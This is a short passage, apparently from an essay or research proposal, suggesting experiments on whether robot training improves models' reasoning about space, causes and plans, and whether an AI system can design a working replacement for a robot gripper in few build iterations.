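Researchers could also test the same four models on questions about space, causes and plans, without using a robot, before and after robot training. This would show whether what they learn from it also carries over to reasoning.

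Researchers could test whether a digital system can design robot hardware by giving it the measurements of the Physical Intelligence gripper that couldn't enter a sleeve or peel an orange. They would ask it for a replacement that does both and survives a million grips, then count how many versions people have to build before one works. If the first or second version works, robot bodies can catch up almost as fast as factories can make them.
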